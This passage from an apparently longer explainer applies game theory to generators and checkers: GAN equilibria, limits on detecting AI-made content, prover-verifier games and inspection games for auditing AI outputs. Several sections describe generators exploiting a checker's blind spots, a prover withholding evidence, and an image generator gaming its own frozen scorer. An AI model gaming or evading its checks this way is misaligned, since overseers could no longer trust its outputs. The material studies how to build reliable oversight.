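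Training directly on the proximal payoff raised the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, in all four CIFAR-10 comparisons. In one, it rose from 5.62 to 6.12. Each proximal update includes 20 optimisation steps for the checker, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

### Restoring the equilibrium with mixtures

A GAN with no pure equilibrium may still have a mixed one, in which the players draw at random from sets of networks. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a mixture of moderate size is enough for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than about ε by switching strategies.

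If the checker has p adjustable parameters, the number of generators needed grows in proportion to p/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. At equilibrium, the checker always outputs 1/2. The theorem assumes that some generator can come arbitrarily close to producing any single chosen output, and that payoffs are bounded and don't change too sharply. The logarithms in the original GAN are unbounded, so they would need slight changes for the theorem to apply. Arora and colleagues also show how to combine the mixture into one network with an extra layer and roughly p² parameters, which gives an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies.

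The proof starts with an infinite mixture of generators that matches the data, then samples a limited number of generators from it. Each sampled generator may produce little more than one picture, so the winning mixture may amount to a list of memorised examples. It wins because a checker with p parameters can't reliably distinguish the full distribution from a random sample of roughly p/ε² examples. More real data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the checker's size. For normally distributed data, Arora and colleagues show that such a sample is as far from the true distribution as the Jensen–Shannon divergence allows, so a checker of unlimited size could tell them apart perfectly.

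In experiments on CIFAR-10, a mixture of five generators and five checkers had an Inception Score of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a standard GAN. A single GAN with five times as many parameters scored 7.34, so the added size alone doesn't explain the gain. Real pictures scored 11.24.

Oliehoek and colleagues show more directly that an equilibrium exists. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a network of fixed size has finitely many possible settings, and the theorems of Nash and von Neumann guarantee an equilibrium when players can mix, or choose among networks at random. Mixing also rules out equilibria that are only local, where no small change to a network's weights helps but a large one would. A player can always shift a little probability to any better network.

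There are far too many possible networks to list, so Oliehoek and colleagues build up a small game. Their method keeps a list of generators and checkers and uses linear programming to find an equilibrium of the game between them, which gives each side a mixture of its networks. It then trains a new network for each side against the other side's mixture. If the new networks beat the mixtures, the method adds them to the list and repeats. Otherwise it stops at what they call a resource-bounded equilibrium, where neither player can find an improvement with the computing power it has. If each player can always get within ε of its best response, neither can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

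Oliehoek and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional data made of 9 or 16 clusters. The mixtures covered every cluster, while ordinary GANs missed some, and the mixed checker's output stayed near 0.5 around the real data, as the theory predicts. For one nine-cluster task, they trained new networks to exploit each finished pair. Even small networks could exploit the ordinary GAN, but the mixture's exploitability stayed near zero against large ones. They chose simple data so that they could see the whole distribution, so it remains open how well the method works on images.

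### Detecting AI-made content

The same mathematics limits detectors of AI-made text and images. Here the generator wins if its output passes as human-made or as a real photograph. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI-made and genuine outputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

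Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, derive the best possible accuracy. A checker should label each output with whichever source is more likely to have produced it. If real and generated outputs are equally common, the accuracy is half the sum, over all outputs, of the larger of the two probabilities. This equals

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

For the generator that drew too many cats, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3, so a checker can be right at most 65% of the time. It reaches that limit by calling every dog real and every cat generated. If the real and generated distributions match, the checker can do no better than always naming the more common source.

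Accuracy depends on how common each source is, so researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead. This is the chance that a checker rates a random AI-made output as more suspicious than a random human-made one, with ties counting as half. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of text detection, credits Sadasivan and colleagues with the upper bound

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

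The AUROC bound follows from the definition of total variation distance (TV). If a checker wrongly flags a share x of human texts, it can flag at most a share x + TV of AI-made texts, capped at 1. Averaging that maximum over all x from 0 to 1 gives the bound. At TV = 0.1, AUROC is at most 0.595, and accuracy on equal numbers of human and AI-made texts is at most 55%. A checker that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts would then miss at least 89% of AI-made ones.

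Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this bound applies to a single sample. If a checker has n independent samples from the same source, the relevant TV is between the distributions of whole n-sample collections, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows if the two sources differ. Detection is therefore possible in principle whenever the two distributions differ at all.

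For example, suppose a feature appears in 50% of human posts and 60% of AI-made posts, and the posts are otherwise identical. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, so a checker can be at most 55% accurate on one post. If it counts how often the feature appears across posts from one account, its accuracy rises to about 84% with 100 posts and about 98% with 400. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), another survey, describes judging a whole Twitter account as a natural application and notes that Chakraborty and colleagues also derive results for samples that aren't independent.

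The reply helps much less when the checker has only one document to judge, or when an account mixes human and AI-made posts. The best possible checker must also know both distributions, which real checkers only estimate. In the example, if the generator halves the difference, the checker needs about four times as many posts for the same accuracy.

### How far image generators are from the limit

Aczel and colleagues also measured how detection depends on the data. They trained a separate diffusion model, a common type of image generator, on each of 19 datasets of small pictures. They then trained six checkers per dataset on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. They estimated each dataset's complexity from the compression ratio of its pictures, with a higher ratio meaning more complex data.

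| Dataset | Compression ratio | Average of six checkers | Small checker on raw pixels | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.16 | 81.7% | 80.3% | 96.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.40 | 76.3% | 72.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.53 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 0.70 | 89.1% | 57.7% | 99.9% |
| Food101 (meals) | 0.75 | 84.8% | 57.7% | 99.9% |

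On average, the checkers did best on data of medium complexity. Aczel and colleagues explain that generators learn simple data almost perfectly, while the variety of complex data hides their mistakes. How well that variety hides mistakes depends heavily on the checker. The small network, with about 40,000 parameters, was little better than chance on CIFAR-10 and Food101. ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters and was pretrained on other images, was almost never wrong on either.

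The accuracy formula also gives a minimum value for TV from a checker's accuracy on balanced data. The fine-tuned ResNet's lowest average accuracy on any dataset was 93.8%, which implies a TV of at least about 0.88. These generators were therefore far from the equilibrium at which detection fails, even on simple data. On a set of medical scans, all the checkers became more accurate as image resolution increased from 32 to 128 pixels across.

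The paper's title describes what would happen if a generator matched the data perfectly, but the paper's experiments don't show generators approaching that point. The experiments also favoured the checkers, because they trained on pictures from the same generator they were tested on, while the generators never trained against the checkers.

### Why indistinguishable outputs can be wrong

As Goodfellow's tutorial explains, a GAN generator learns about the reference data only through the checker, which rewards output that resembles the data. If the data contain mistakes, a generator that matches the data perfectly makes the same mistakes just as often.

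Suppose 10% of the solutions in a reference set of mathematics problems are wrong, and the checker can recognise wrong solutions. At equilibrium, 10% of the generator's solutions are also wrong. The checker gives correct and incorrect solutions the same score, so 90% of the solutions it accepts are correct, however many it accepts.

If 90% of the reference solutions are correct, a generator that always gave correct solutions would not be at equilibrium. When the checker sees equal numbers of solutions from the generator and the reference set, the best checker would give each correct solution a 0.9/1.9 = 47% chance of coming from the reference set, and any incorrect one a 100% chance. The generator could then raise its payoff by making mistakes, because the checker would take them for reference solutions.

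A checker of limited ability can make matters worse, because if it can't recognise a particular kind of mistake, the generator loses nothing by making that mistake more often than it occurs in the reference data. The generator's output can therefore be indistinguishable from the reference data to such a checker and still fall short of even the 90%.

### A critic that compares a model's answers with experts'

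*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the GAN idea to language models that reason before answering. Its method, RARO, is for tasks such as writing, where experts have supplied good answers but no program can check new ones. The generator answers a question. The checker, called the critic, receives this answer alongside an expert's and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. One language model plays both roles, and reinforcement learning trains both at once.

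| Checker's verdict | Checker's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the generator's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | τ_crit | τ_pol |

The game is constant-sum only if the two tie rewards add up to 1. In tests on mathematics problems, the best values were 0.55 for the checker and 0.6 for the generator, a total of 1.15. If the checker can't tell the answers apart, it earns 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.55 by declaring a tie. A tie also gives the generator a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. Both players do better than if the checker guessed, so the game is mixed-motive.

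Cai and colleagues have the checker compare answers and allow it to declare a tie, because a GAN checker does no better than chance at equilibrium. When the checker judged single answers, its verdicts became more random as the generator improved, and training became unstable. Cai and colleagues also store old answers and train the checker on them so that it can still recognize earlier mistakes.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks. Countdown asks for a way to combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a broad set of mathematics problems. The third task was writing poetry, and GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate for poetry. A "verifier" is a program that checks answers against the truth.

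| Task and model size | Best alternative without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | not available |

RARO beat every alternative that lacked a verifier, including direct imitation of the expert answers. It came close to training with a verifier on Countdown, where answers are easy to check, but fell 7 to 10 points short on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. In poetry, GPT-5 judged the expert's work better in three-quarters of the comparisons.

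Removing any one part of the method lowered accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the checker judged single answers, to 38.6% without the tie option, and to 35.4% without the store of old answers. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the evidence for the tie option is weaker than for the other two parts.

The checker remained useful after training, unlike a GAN checker at equilibrium. Cai and colleagues had the smallest model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the checker to run a knockout tournament among them. Accuracy rose to 53.6%, so the checker could still pick out better answers.

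RARO's success in mathematics depends on the experts usually being right. If a problem has only one correct answer and the expert gives it, a generator that matches the expert is also correct. If the experts shared a common mistake, the checker would learn to treat it as a sign of expertise, and the generator would earn reward for repeating it.

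## Deciding which system commits to its strategy first

Unlike RARO's critic, which learns to recognise experts' answers, the checker in a prover-verifier game earns its reward by reaching the correct answer on training problems with known answers. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* and found that the same payoffs can produce a trustworthy checker or a useless one, depending on which system commits to its strategy first. Here the checker commits to a rule for what it accepts, rather than to how often it inspects, as it did in the solving-and-guessing game.

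### The two losses

The game is about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a large Sudoku-style puzzle has a solution. The prover sees the puzzle and sends a message, which could be a filled-in grid or nonsense. The checker sees both and gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover always claims the answer is yes, so a high probability amounts to accepting its claim.

Each system tries to minimise a loss:

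checker's loss = average of −log(probability the checker gives to the correct answer)

prover's loss = average of −log(probability the checker gives to "yes").

Suppose the checker gives "yes" a probability of 90%. If the puzzle has a solution, both systems lose 0.11. If it has none, the prover still loses 0.11, but the checker loses 2.30. The game is therefore mixed-motive, because the systems' interests align when the claim is true and conflict when it is false, as in the accept-or-reject table.

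The theory assumes that the checker can choose a rule, v*, that is complete and sound, with no errors on any problem.

For the puzzles, v* accepts a message only if it is a correctly filled-in grid. The checker can apply this rule without being able to solve the puzzle. It can also accept everything, reject everything, or mix several rules. The theorems assume that the checker has a sound rule available, and they are about whether the players will settle on it. This is a strong assumption, because the theorems don't help if the checker is too weak to have such a rule.

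### Eight orders of play

Three things happen in the game: the prover fixes its strategy, the checker fixes its strategy, and the problem is revealed. For a neural network, fixing a strategy means fixing its weights. The two systems can move at the same time or one after the other, and the problem can be revealed before, between or after their moves, which gives eight possible orders.

For each order of commitment, Anil and colleagues ask whether every complete and sound pair is an equilibrium, which would make equilibrium necessary, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound, which would make it sufficient. The last column shows whether they found that gradient descent reaches the desired pair in a small example, described below.

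| Order | Necessary | Sufficient | What goes wrong | Learning succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Yes, from nearby |
| Checker, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Yes, from nearby |
| Both together, problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem | Yes |
| Problem, both together | No | No | Trivial checker | No |
| Problem, checker, prover | No | No | Trivial checker | No |
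| Problem, prover, checker | No | No | Trivial checker | No |
| Prover, problem, checker | No | No | Trivial checker | No |
| Prover, checker, problem | No | No | Prover hides information | No |

Equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient only when the checker commits before it sees the problem and before the prover moves.

### How the other six orders fail

In four of the orders, the checker sees the puzzle before choosing its rule. It can then get a loss of zero by accepting every message if the puzzle has a solution and rejecting every message if it doesn't. Such a rule doesn't depend on what the message says, and it is useless for the next puzzle. It is still a best response even though the checker can't solve the puzzle, because the definition of a best response ignores how hard a strategy is to find. Something similar happens when an engineer keeps revising a test suite until it gives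 the right verdict on one program.

When the prover and the checker choose their strategies at the same time, before the problem is given, they may fail to coordinate. Suppose half the puzzles have solutions, the checker always answers 50%, and the prover always sends a blank message. If only the prover changes and starts sending filled-in grids, the checker ignores them and still answers 50%. If only the checker changes and starts reading the messages, it finds only blanks. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, though a better one exists. The blank-message equilibrium is fragile, because the checker gains by reading the messages if the prover sends even a few filled-in grids.

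If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send no useful information. If it commits to sending a solution whenever one exists, the checker learns to give "yes" a probability of 0.99 when it receives a solution and 0.01 when it doesn't. The prover then loses 0.01 on the half of the puzzles that have a solution and 4.61 on the half that don't, an average of about 2.31. If it commits to sending blanks, the checker can only give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover loses 0.69 on every puzzle. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

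This result depends on the logarithm in the prover's loss. When half the puzzles have solutions, a well-calibrated checker gives "yes" an average probability of 50%, whatever the prover reveals. The logarithm penalises a very low probability much more than it rewards a very high one, so the prover does best when the checker gives "yes" a probability of 50% every time. If the prover's loss were 1 minus the probability of "yes", its average loss would be 0.5 whatever it revealed, and it would have no reason to hide anything.

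Other games can work well when the prover commits first. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover, Alice, deliberately commits first because the method for constructing her opponent Bob's strategy works only once hers is fixed. The best order therefore has to be worked out for each game.

### Why the checker should go first

The proof for the two successful orders has two parts. First, suppose the checker commits to v*. The prover's best response is to send a valid proof whenever one exists, and nothing it sends can get a false claim accepted. The checker's loss is then zero, the lowest possible. Neither player can do better, so the pair is an equilibrium.

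Second, suppose the checker commits to a rule that is incomplete or unsound. Then either no message can get some true claim accepted, or some message can get a false claim accepted. Since the prover plays its best response, the checker's loss is above zero. The checker could have reduced its loss to zero by committing to v*, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

The second part of the theorem fails when the players choose their strategies simultaneously, because a checker that switches to v* may still face a prover that sends blanks. When the checker commits first, the prover adapts to the checker's strategy. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a similar theorem for a game with a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one, and uses that game to train language models.

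The proof also requires every problem to have some chance of appearing, because the checker's loss is an average and mistakes on problems that never appear don't affect it. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that when no perfect rule is available, equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They call a system valid if its highest probability of rejecting a true claim and its highest probability of accepting a false one add up to less than 1.

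A checker that minimises its average error rate can commit to an invalid rule. Suppose half of all claims are false. Rule A is always right, except that it always accepts one particular false claim, which makes up 0.1% of cases. Rule B accepts every true claim and accepts each false claim with probability 1/4. The checker commits to rule A because its average error rate is 0.1%, compared with 12.5% for rule B. But rule A isn't valid, because one false claim always gets through. Rule B is valid because its error probability is at most 1/4 on any claim, so a false claim is very unlikely to pass every time if the check is run several times.

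Hammond and Adam-Day solve this by scoring both players on the worst case instead of the average. The checker would then choose rule B. They prove that, with these losses, a pair is valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium with the checker leading, provided a valid system exists. However, a finite set of training problems may not include the worst case. One of their suggestions is to add a third player that searches for problems on which the checker fails.

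### A small example that can be solved exactly

Anil and colleagues also study whether gradient descent finds the desired pair. In their example, based on the binary erasure channel from information theory, the problem is a single digit, 0 or 1, and the prover claims that it is 1. The checker sees only the prover's message. The prover can send "1" only if the digit is 1 and "0" only if it is 0, but it can always send a blank, so it can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

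Let *a* be the probability that the prover sends "1" when the digit is 1, and *b* the probability that it sends "0" when the digit is 0. If both digits are equally common, the best checker responds to a blank by giving the digit 1 a probability of

(1 − a) / (2 − a − b).

Suppose *a* and *b* both start at 0.5, so the checker gives a blank 50%. When the digit is 1, the prover does better by sending "1", which the checker almost always accepts, so *a* rises. When the digit is 0, the prover does better by sending a blank than by sending "0", so *b* falls. Once *a* reaches 0.9 and *b* reaches 0.1, the checker gives a blank only 10%. Eventually, the prover proves every true claim, and the checker treats a blank as a sign that the claim is false.

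The theorem states that gradient descent reaches this result in the simultaneous game from any starting point where the prover has some chance of sending each permitted message. Gradient descent needs suitable learning rates and a small adjustment that keeps the checker's probabilities away from exactly 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the checker learns much faster than the prover, so it stays close to its best response. When the checker leads, Anil and colleagues show convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium.

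A second theorem covers a prover that leads and accounts for the checker's response at each step. This prover learns to send only blanks. The checker responds the same way in both cases, so the outcomes differ because this prover anticipates the response. A prover that doesn't look ahead reduces its loss against the current checker at each step, but the checker's responses eventually leave it with a loss of about 2.31 instead of 0.69. The encouraging convergence result therefore depends on the prover not looking ahead.

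Economists have studied similar games, in which a sender chooses what evidence to show a receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) lists several papers, starting with Glazer and Rubinstein in 2004, that identify conditions under which the receiver gains nothing by committing first. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) restates one such result, by Hart, Kremer and Perry. If senders tell the whole truth whenever they lose nothing by it, the receiver can do as well without commitment as with the best commitment. In the erasure example, this assumption rules out the equilibrium in which the prover sends only blanks and the checker ignores its messages. But these results concern evidence that a sender can withhold and can't fake, whereas a neural network may accept a false proof.

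### Testing a frozen checker

Anil and colleagues tested the game on the erasure example, with 16 possible messages, and on a visual task called FindThePlus. In FindThePlus, a 10 × 10 image of red and blue squares contains one plus sign, and the checker has to determine its color. The checker can look at only a few small parts of the image, so it relies on the prover to tell it where to look.

Training a leader to anticipate its follower takes a lot of computation, so the prover and checker were instead trained with alternating updates, which aim for a Nash equilibrium. The checker was then frozen and tested both by training the prover further against it and by directly adjusting the message for each problem to maximize the chance that the checker accepts it. These tests correspond to the two orders in which the checker goes first, and they also give an estimate of the prover's exploitability.

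High accuracy during training wouldn't be enough to show that the checker is reliable, because it may have learned to recognise a "tell", some feature of the prover's messages that happens to accompany the correct answer. A stronger prover could stop giving the tell or imitate it when its answer is wrong.

For comparison, other prover-checker pairs were trained collaboratively, with the prover rewarded for helping the checker reach the correct answer. Recall is the share of true claims that the checker accepts.

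| Task and test | Game: recall | Game: "precision" | Collaborative: recall | Collaborative: "precision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, optimised prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure, optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, optimised prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Precision normally means the share of accepted claims that are true, which is the same as reliability. It can't be zero if the checker accepts every true claim. The paper's captions label the same figures "specificity", the share of false claims that the checker rejects, which makes more sense. If that is what they measure, the collaboratively trained checkers accepted every false claim, so their reliability was 50% with equal numbers of true and false claims. The 0.99 implies a false acceptance rate of about 1% on either reading.

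The collaboratively trained checkers saw only helpful messages during training, so nothing pushed them to learn to test those messages. In FindThePlus, the prover sends the location of a blue plus if there is one, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch it can find. The checker trained in the game learned to look at that location and decide for itself whether it contains a blue plus.

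These results show that training can produce a robust checker, but not how often it does. In the erasure example, training continued until the frozen checker had perfect scores. For FindThePlus, Anil and colleagues report the best of four runs, at the point in training when the checker did best against optimised messages, and note that its performance fluctuated throughout. Both tasks have a simple checking procedure. The optimisers may also have missed some false proofs that the checkers would accept.

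### What commitment means for software

The owner of a learned checker can commit by freezing its weights while generators adapt to it. Publishing the checker also helps because others can see its rule and notice if it changes. The kernel of Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, is an example of a fixed public checker. But as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of checker errors in reinforcement learning, the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may not capture the intended problem.

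To give a checker the benefits of leading, an engineer has to freeze it and also choose its rule with the generator's response in mind. The engineer could approximate this by training a new generator against each candidate checker and choosing the checker that accepts the fewest incorrect outputs after training. If the engineer instead freezes a checker because it did well on old outputs, the generator may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

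In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained an image generator using scores from its own language model, which judged how well each image matched its prompt. With the scoring model frozen, the generator's scores rose, but its result on GenEval, a separate test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points. The result fell by 9.4 points when the scoring model shared the weights being trained, so freezing it prevented only part of the drop.

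The frozen scores also became less informative as the generator changed. Their rank correlation with three outside judges' scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan then tried updating the scoring model between rounds of training, using labels it had produced itself. Agreement recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth. A method that fixed the scoring model early in training and had the outside judges score one image in 16 worked much better.

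*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also reports that a frozen checker made more and more mistakes as the generator improved. With the checker frozen, the generator did worse on all five benchmarks than when both systems kept learning.

A checker may therefore need updates, but frequent updates can make it the follower. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that, under certain conditions, the side that updates much more slowly becomes the leader. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers adapt to it and the filter leads. If it retrains every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because their best strategy is to write emails based on how the next version of the filter will treat them.

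To keep the lead, the checker's owner has to leave each version in place long enough for generators to adapt to it. During that time, generators can keep exploiting its mistakes. Each new version also needs its own stress tests, since results for the old one may no longer apply. The new version may also reject correct outputs that generators had learned to present in the form the old one accepted.

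Committing first isn't always an advantage. In an example from Zrnic and colleagues, a company uses linear regression to predict an outcome from people's characteristics, which people can shift by up to a fixed amount to raise their predicted outcomes. Suppose the limit is 2 and the vector of true coefficients has length 1. If the company commits first, its loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.40, and people raise their predicted outcomes by 0.40 on average. If the people commit first, the company's loss falls to 0.25 and the average increase in predicted outcomes is 0.50.

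Both sides do better when the people lead because the people then shift their characteristics by only 1, since a larger shift would make the company rely on those characteristics less. If the company has already fixed its rule, they have no such reason for restraint and shift by 2. Any rule the company could choose that uses these characteristics is vulnerable to the shift. In the prover-verifier game, however, v* is immune to anything the prover does, so the checker can reduce its loss to zero by committing to v*.

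## Setting how often to check when checking costs something

A sound rule for accepting outputs helps only when the checker applies it, and applying it usually takes time or money. A test suite uses computing time, and a mathematician who reads a proof charges by the hour. The checker's owner therefore has to decide what share of the outputs to check.

Game theorists use inspection games to study how often to check. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspector who verifies that another party is keeping a legal obligation, such as an arms control treaty, when that party may gain by violating it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from disarmament problems in the 1960s to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

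In Melvin Dresher's 1962 model, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are chances to cheat. Suppose a generator produces two outputs and can cheat on at most one, while the checker has a single check. The generator knows whether the checker has used it. The checker gains 1 if it catches cheating and loses 1 if it misses it, the generator's payoffs are the opposite, and both get 0 if the generator doesn't cheat. If the checker always checked the same output, the generator would cheat on the other, so at equilibrium the checker randomizes, checking the first output one time in three.

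This game can be zero-sum because checks are limited in number but don't reduce the checker's payoff. If they did, inspecting honest work would hurt the checker without benefiting the generator, so no rescaling would make the payoffs sum to a constant. Michael Maschler studied a non-constant-sum inspection game in 1966.

### A worked example

Suppose the generator can do honest work, which always gives a correct output, or take a shortcut, which always gives a wrong one. A shortcut leaves the generator 2 better off than honest work if the checker skips the output, and 6 worse off if the checker catches it. Checks never err. The checker loses 1 for each check and 10 for each wrong output it accepts. The generator's payoff is listed first.

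| | Checker checks | Checker skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest work** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Shortcut** | −6, −1 | 2, −10 |

As in the solving-and-guessing game, the only equilibrium is mixed. If a share s of outputs are shortcuts, skipping costs the checker 10s on average and checking costs it 1, so s is 10%. If the checker checks a share q of outputs, a shortcut earns the generator 2(1 − q) − 6q = 2 − 8q on average, compared with 0 from honest work, so q is 25%. In general,

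shortcut rate = cost of a check / cost of accepting an error

checking rate = gain from a shortcut / (gain + penalty).

| Payoffs | Outputs checked | Shortcuts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 10% | 92.3% |
| Penalty doubled to 12 | 14% | 10% | 91.3% |
| Checking cost halved to 0.5 | 25% | 5% | 96.2% |

Doubling the penalty leaves the shortcut rate at 10% and makes the accepted outputs slightly less reliable, because the checker catches fewer shortcuts. Halving the cost of a check halves the shortcut rate to 5%.

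### Why each player's rate depends on the other's payoffs

It is a mistake to treat the checking rate as fixed, like the chance of rain, and so expect a larger penalty to reduce shortcuts. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because Crusoe behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

Tsebelis's main example is a game between drivers, who may speed, and police, who may patrol. If the fine goes up, drivers speed less at first. The police then have little to enforce and patrol less, so speeding becomes worthwhile again. At the new equilibrium, drivers speed as often as before and the police patrol less. Rewards for good behaviour have the same effect. In the worked example, if better tools made honest work worth 1 more to the generator, checking would fall to 12.5% and shortcuts would stay at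 10%.

Tsebelis concludes that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitor's payoffs. For an AI checker, this means reducing the resources each check uses or increasing the penalty for accepting errors. His empirical support is thin. He cites a 1978 review that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime, but this doesn't show that they have no effect.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, object that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. When the players move simultaneously, they argue, it holds only for discrete choices and small enough changes in payoffs. In the worked example, raising the generator's payoff from honest work by more than 2 would be too large a change, because shortcuts would then never benefit the generator and would disappear.

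The result also depends on every check costing the same. Suppose instead that the cost of one more check rises steadily with the checking rate, from 0.5 at 0% to 1 at 25%. Doubling the penalty still lowers the checking rate to 14%, but one more check then costs only 0.79, so shortcuts fall to 7.9%.

Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debate in *Crime and Punishment* whether a single round between two players is an adequate model. Bianco argues for a repeated game. A generator and a checker may interact thousands of times, so his argument applies to them if either can take later rounds into account.

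### Committing to a checking rate

The result changes if the checker's owner fixes the rate in advance and the generator adapts to it. At a rate of 26%, a shortcut earns the generator 2 − 8 × 0.26 = −0.08, so it always does honest work. The checker's loss falls from 1 to 0.26, and every accepted output is correct. A larger penalty now helps as well. Doubling it lowers the required rate to just over 14% and the checker's loss to about 0.14.

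At a checking rate of exactly 25%, honest work and shortcuts have the same payoff, so the owner should check slightly more often. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) similarly derives audit policies under a pessimistic assumption about which equilibrium the agents will play.

The commitment must be binding, as in the solving-and-guessing game. Tsebelis argues that moving first wouldn't help the police, because they would want to patrol less as soon as drivers obeyed the law, but if the police can change their plan, they haven't committed to it. His disagreement with Hirshleifer and Rasmusen is therefore partly about whether anything prevents the monitor from changing its rate of checking. For software, the owner can set the rate in code that the checker can't alter.

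Commitment also works when the number of checks is limited. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) finds that an inspector who commits can use the same random schedule as in the simultaneous game. The other side then acts legally for as long as inspections remain, instead of randomizing between legal and illegal action. But *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that an enforcer sometimes does better by letting the offender move first and then matching enforcement to the violations it sees. Whether committing or waiting is better depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

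*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reports a test in which a "Risk Manager" audited a language-model agent's claims at a fixed rate of 30%. Under stricter punishment, the share of audits that failed dropped to 17%. This fits the theory, because the auditor couldn't respond to better behaviour by checking less.

The generator must also be unable to predict which outputs the checker will pick. A language model asked to "check a quarter of these at random" may not do so. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that no tested model reliably followed prescribed probabilities without a randomisation tool. The owner should therefore draw the sample with an ordinary random number generator.

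### Checks that miss errors or raise false alarms

Suppose a check catches only a share d of shortcuts, rather than all of them as assumed so far. A shortcut then earns the generator 2 − 8qd on average, so the checking rate needed to deter it rises to 25%/d. The checker also gains less from each check, so shortcuts must be more frequent before checking is worthwhile.

| Shortcuts a check catches | Shortcuts at equilibrium | Outputs checked at equilibrium | Checker's loss at equilibrium | Loss if it commits |
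|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 33% | 83% | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 9.0 | Deterrence impossible |

If a check catches fewer than 25% of shortcuts, the generator gains by taking them even when the checker checks everything. All its outputs are then wrong, so reliability is zero. The size of the penalty matters in this case even without commitment, because doubling it lowers the minimum detection rate from 25% to about 14%. A checker that catches 20% of shortcuts could then deter them.

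False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they punish honest work. Suppose a check catches 50% of shortcuts but also flags 10% of correct outputs. The generator receives the same penalty of 6 for a false alarm, and the checker loses 2 by rejecting good work. The checking rate needed to deter shortcuts rises from 50% to 59%. If the checker commits to that rate, its loss rises from 0.50 to 0.71 per output, and the generator loses 0.35 per output even though it never takes a shortcut. If a check flagged more than a third of correct outputs, no checking rate would deter shortcuts.

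False alarms hurt both players, which *Inspector Leadership* (2009) gives as a reason to doubt zero-sum inspection models even when the other party cheats. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find that announcing the inspection procedure in advance can still secure compliance when false alarms are possible, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

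### A language model that stopped checking

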